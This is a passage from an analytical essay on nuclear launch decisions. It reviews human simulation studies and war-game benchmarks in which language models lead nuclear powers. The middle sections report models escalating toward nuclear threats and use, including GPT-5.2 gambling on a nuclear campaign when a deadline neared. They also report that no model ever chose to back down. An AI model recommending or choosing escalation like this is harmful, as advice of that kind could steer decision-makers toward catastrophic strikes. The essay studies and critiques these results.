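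In the simulation, military staff offer participants three ways to retaliate. *15 Minutes to Save the World*, a page from Kütt's institute, IFSH, gives the expected deaths as 5 million to 45 million, depending on the option chosen. The simulation ends when a military aide displays the launch codes, so participants never see the consequences of their decision.

About two-thirds of the participants launched nuclear weapons, even when they had heard that the alarm might be false. ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, which reprints a Guardian reporter's account of taking part, quotes Kütt describing a larger majority in December 2021, when he said that "only very few decided not to respond". The two statements may cover different groups of participants. Weiner's explanation is that people in a crisis fall back on familiar military language and try to save the missiles before they think about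 saving lives.

Public accounts of the experiment don't give the number of people who took part or the number who questioned the warning. The second number is the important one for false alarms, because better information might help people who weigh the evidence and wrongly decide that the attack is real, but not people who never ask whether it is real. The accounts also don't compare launch rates with and without the caution about a false alarm, so they can't show whether the caution had any effect. Weiner and Kütt (*Nuclear Biscuit*, 2025) deposited transcripts of the sessions and follow-up interviews in a research archive, with release set for December 2025. Other researchers could use them to count how many participants questioned the warning.

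The list of options probably explains some of the launches. Waiting was apparently not among the three choices, so participants who wanted to wait had to think of it themselves. Weiner later tested this in a separate survey, described in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. When the list included "don't launch", more people decided against launching. Many of those who changed would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths, which suggests they had wanted to avoid a launch but had not realised they could. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, want "do not launch" and "pause and verify" to appear on the same page as the strikes and in the same format. Software that drew up a president's options could easily present them this way or omit them.

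The two-thirds figure is not an estimate of how often a real president would launch. Participants knew that nobody would die, and they had put on a headset to experience a nuclear attack, so they may have thought a false alarm unlikely. A president would also know how tense relations were that week and would have advisers to argue with. These problems matter less when comparing the two groups, because they affect both alike. Weiner's survey is therefore decent evidence that an explicit option to wait would make a launch less likely, though the effect on a president could be much larger or smaller than on volunteers.

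### What people bring to the decision

People can judge nuclear strikes inconsistently even when no machine misleads them. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of the survey that Slovic and Lin drew on, in which Americans chose between a ground war with Iran and a nuclear strike. Groups of the 2,957 participants read different forecasts of American deaths in the ground war, from 100 to 40,000, and some read no figure.

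When participants were given no figure for American deaths, 13.8 per cent supported a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. Support rose to 50 per cent when the forecast was 40,000 American deaths. For a strike that would kill 2 million civilians, it rose from 14.8 to 35.9 per cent. More than a fifth of participants still preferred a nuclear strike when the ground war was expected to kill only 100 Americans.

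Some of this reflects values and is not necessarily bias. A person may sincerely put soldiers from their own country first. It can also be consistent to reject a strike that kills 2 million and then accept one that kills 100,000, as 169 people did when the smaller strike became available. A better test is to compare the two halves of the sample at the end of the survey, when everyone could choose between the ground war, the smaller strike and the larger strike. Among those who had first considered the smaller strike, 32.2 per cent chose one of the two strikes, compared with 40 per cent of those who had first considered the larger one. The strike each person considered first was chosen at random, so the order seems to have moved about one person in thirteen towards using a nuclear weapon.

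Participants' punitiveness made a bigger difference. Slovic and colleagues measured it by scoring them on eight attitudes they connect with a wish to punish, such as support for the death penalty and the belief that some people deserve to suffer. The most punitive group was almost five times as likely as the least punitive to support a strike. Republicans were about twice as likely as Democrats to support one, but most of that gap disappeared among people with similar scores.

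When a human makes the final decision, the choice may therefore depend on that person's character and on the order of the briefing, which is a good reason not to treat human control as a safeguard by itself. This is not evidence that a machine would choose better, and about 70 per cent of all choices in the survey were for the ground war. The scenario also had no time limit, and participants did not have to judge whether a warning was true.

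NTI's *Risky Business*, a commentary on the study, suggests that when there is no urgency, a president should be required to consult the cabinet, military advisers and others before deciding to use nuclear weapons. This requirement would cover a case like the Iranian one, but it would help with a missile warning only if the president had already decided to ride out the attack.

### Games between language models

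Researchers have also put language models in the leader's place. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, summarise two early examples. For *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries in a war game. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

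*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used three newer language models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced a move and then chose its actual move. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from thirty actions that ranged from complete surrender to nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

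| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the threshold for nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened all-out nuclear attack, or went further | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Games won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Games won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

At least one side passed the threshold for nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. This figure, which newspapers reported, is best read as an upper limit. Threats to destroy cities rank above limited nuclear use on Payne's scale, so a model that went straight to such a threat would count as having passed the threshold without using a nuclear weapon. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, and only once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, because the game sometimes replaced a model's nuclear move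 with a more extreme one to simulate a technical failure or an unauthorised act.

The rules also rewarded aggression. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, makes this criticism and adds that the models still nearly always stopped short of attacking cities. The criticism is fair for the 95 per cent figure, because a player who wants to win such a game has good reason to escalate. The rules explain less well why no model, even when losing, ever chose any of the eight actions, out of thirty, that involved some degree of backing down. The mildest move any model made was to return to the positions held before the crisis, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices.

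### What the deadline changed

Twelve of Payne's games ended after a fixed number of turns, between 12 and 20, and the models were told this. GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with a deadline. It passed the threshold for nuclear use in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with one. Its highest level of escalation was typically moving nuclear weapons forward in open-ended games and threatening cities in games with a deadline. In one game it showed restraint for eighteen turns, and its opponent, Gemini, predicted a conventional attack on the last turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose a nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war. Claude's highest level of escalation hardly changed with a deadline, although it won far fewer games.

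The games with deadlines also had different scenarios from the open-ended games. In one, the enemy was about to launch a first strike, and in another it meant to overthrow the government, whereas the open-ended games were about alliances and shifting power. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. The contest over mineral deposits is the most useful for separating them, because losing it would not have destroyed the country. GPT-5.2 passed the threshold for nuclear use in both of its games in that scenario, which suggests that the deadline had some effect of its own.

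But the deadline in these games left a model as much time to reason on the last turn as on the first. It made a losing position final, and GPT-5.2 gambled when it was going to lose anyway. A president with ten minutes to judge a warning is short of time to think, so the games don't show whether two extra minutes would help. They are a good reason to test any decision-support system both with and without deadlines, since a model that looks cautious in an open-ended test may not be cautious under a deadline.

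### Bargaining is not a false alarm

No model in Payne's scenarios had to judge an ambiguous tactical warning. The models were bargaining and had to work out how far the other side would go. The first-strike scenario came closest to a nuclear alarm. It gave both sides strategic warning, telling them with high confidence that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear attack, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that hesitation meant annihilation. Gemini started an all-out war by the fourth turn. Given those instructions, striking first was close to the right answer, and none of the thirty available actions let a model check the intelligence.

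The accidents in these games are a little closer to false alarms. In 86 per cent of games, a model saw its opponent make an extreme move and could not know that the move was unintended. However, the model was interpreting a real action, not a false report of one. Burga's test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is more relevant to false alarms than these games are, although it used older models.

Jensen and colleagues used single questions instead of a game. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about whether to escalate a crisis. Eight models from American and Chinese developers chose from a short list of actions to recommend for a named country. They answered every version of every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

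Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers about escalation. Threats to use them were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the gap between its 64 per cent in Payne's games and less than 2 per cent here must come largely from how the researchers set up the choice. Part of the gap arises because Payne's figure counts games and this one counts answers. GPT-5.2 made about twenty moves in an average game, and a 2 per cent chance on each move would lead to nuclear use in about a third of games. The rest probably comes from the rewards for escalation and the more desperate scenarios in Payne's games. A rate of nuclear use from one simulation cannot be applied to another, still less to a real government.

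The comparisons within the benchmark are more informative. Across all eight models, an average of 31 per cent of answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use when the country was North Korea, compared with 10 per cent when it was the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, because countries have different forces and doctrines. Telling the models that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the share by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek's model and four for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no significant change.

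The models often changed their answers when asked the same question again. All five attempts agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. An adviser who asked only once would miss this disagreement. Asking five times would expose it and take very little longer, but agreement would not prove the advice sound. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models and also recommended nuclear use most often.

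The benchmark has no correct answers, because experts disagree about what a state should do in such crises. It therefore cannot measure how often a model responds to a false warning as if it were real. Measuring that would require scenarios in which the researchers had decided beforehand whether the attack was real.

### Whether a leader would listen

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary, objects that studies like Payne's examine a situation no government will create. Leaders have already promised to keep the launch decision under human control, and the commentary argues that they gave up nothing by doing so. In its view, politicians confident enough to reach high office will not hand the most important decision of their lives to a machine, or follow its advice against their own judgement, and authoritarian rulers are even less willing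 to share power. It adds that armed forces have little use for AI in choosing nuclear targets, which are mostly large, fixed and selected in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions.

This is a convincing argument against handing over the launch decision, and Payne agrees that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The Chinese evidence is weaker than it looks, because a secret programme would not appear in published requests. The point about fixed targets does not apply to early warning, where the difficulty is telling whether an attack is happening at all.

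But advice can shape a decision without making it, which is the reason Jensen and colleagues give for testing the models. *Devil on the Shoulder* argues that decision-support systems may create an illusion of certainty in crises that are inherently uncertain. AI Frontiers expects leaders to resist advice that contradicts their own judgement, but a president woken by a missile warning has not yet formed a judgement. If a language model has summarised the intelligence or drawn up the options for the briefing, the president may never know that it gave any advice. The commanders who planned to board the Chinese ship in 2026 were apparently in that position. Burga's experiment suggests that false advice can sway people even when they can see the data.

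AI Frontiers accepts part of this. It warns that AI could mislead the people who decide, and reports that American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images. The remaining disagreement is over how much a leader's confidence would protect against bad advice. Games in which the model itself makes the decision cannot settle that, because they leave out the person who would read the advice. They can show which models tend to recommend threats, and how much the wording of a question or a deadline changes the recommendation.

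The European Leadership Network (2026) has tried including that person. At a workshop on human and machine bias, members of its network for younger specialists worked through a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis, with uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs. A larger experiment could do the same with The Nuclear Biscuit, using a mix of real attacks and false alarms. Some participants playing the president would receive an AI assessment, some the same assessment from a human adviser, and some only the separate sensor reports.
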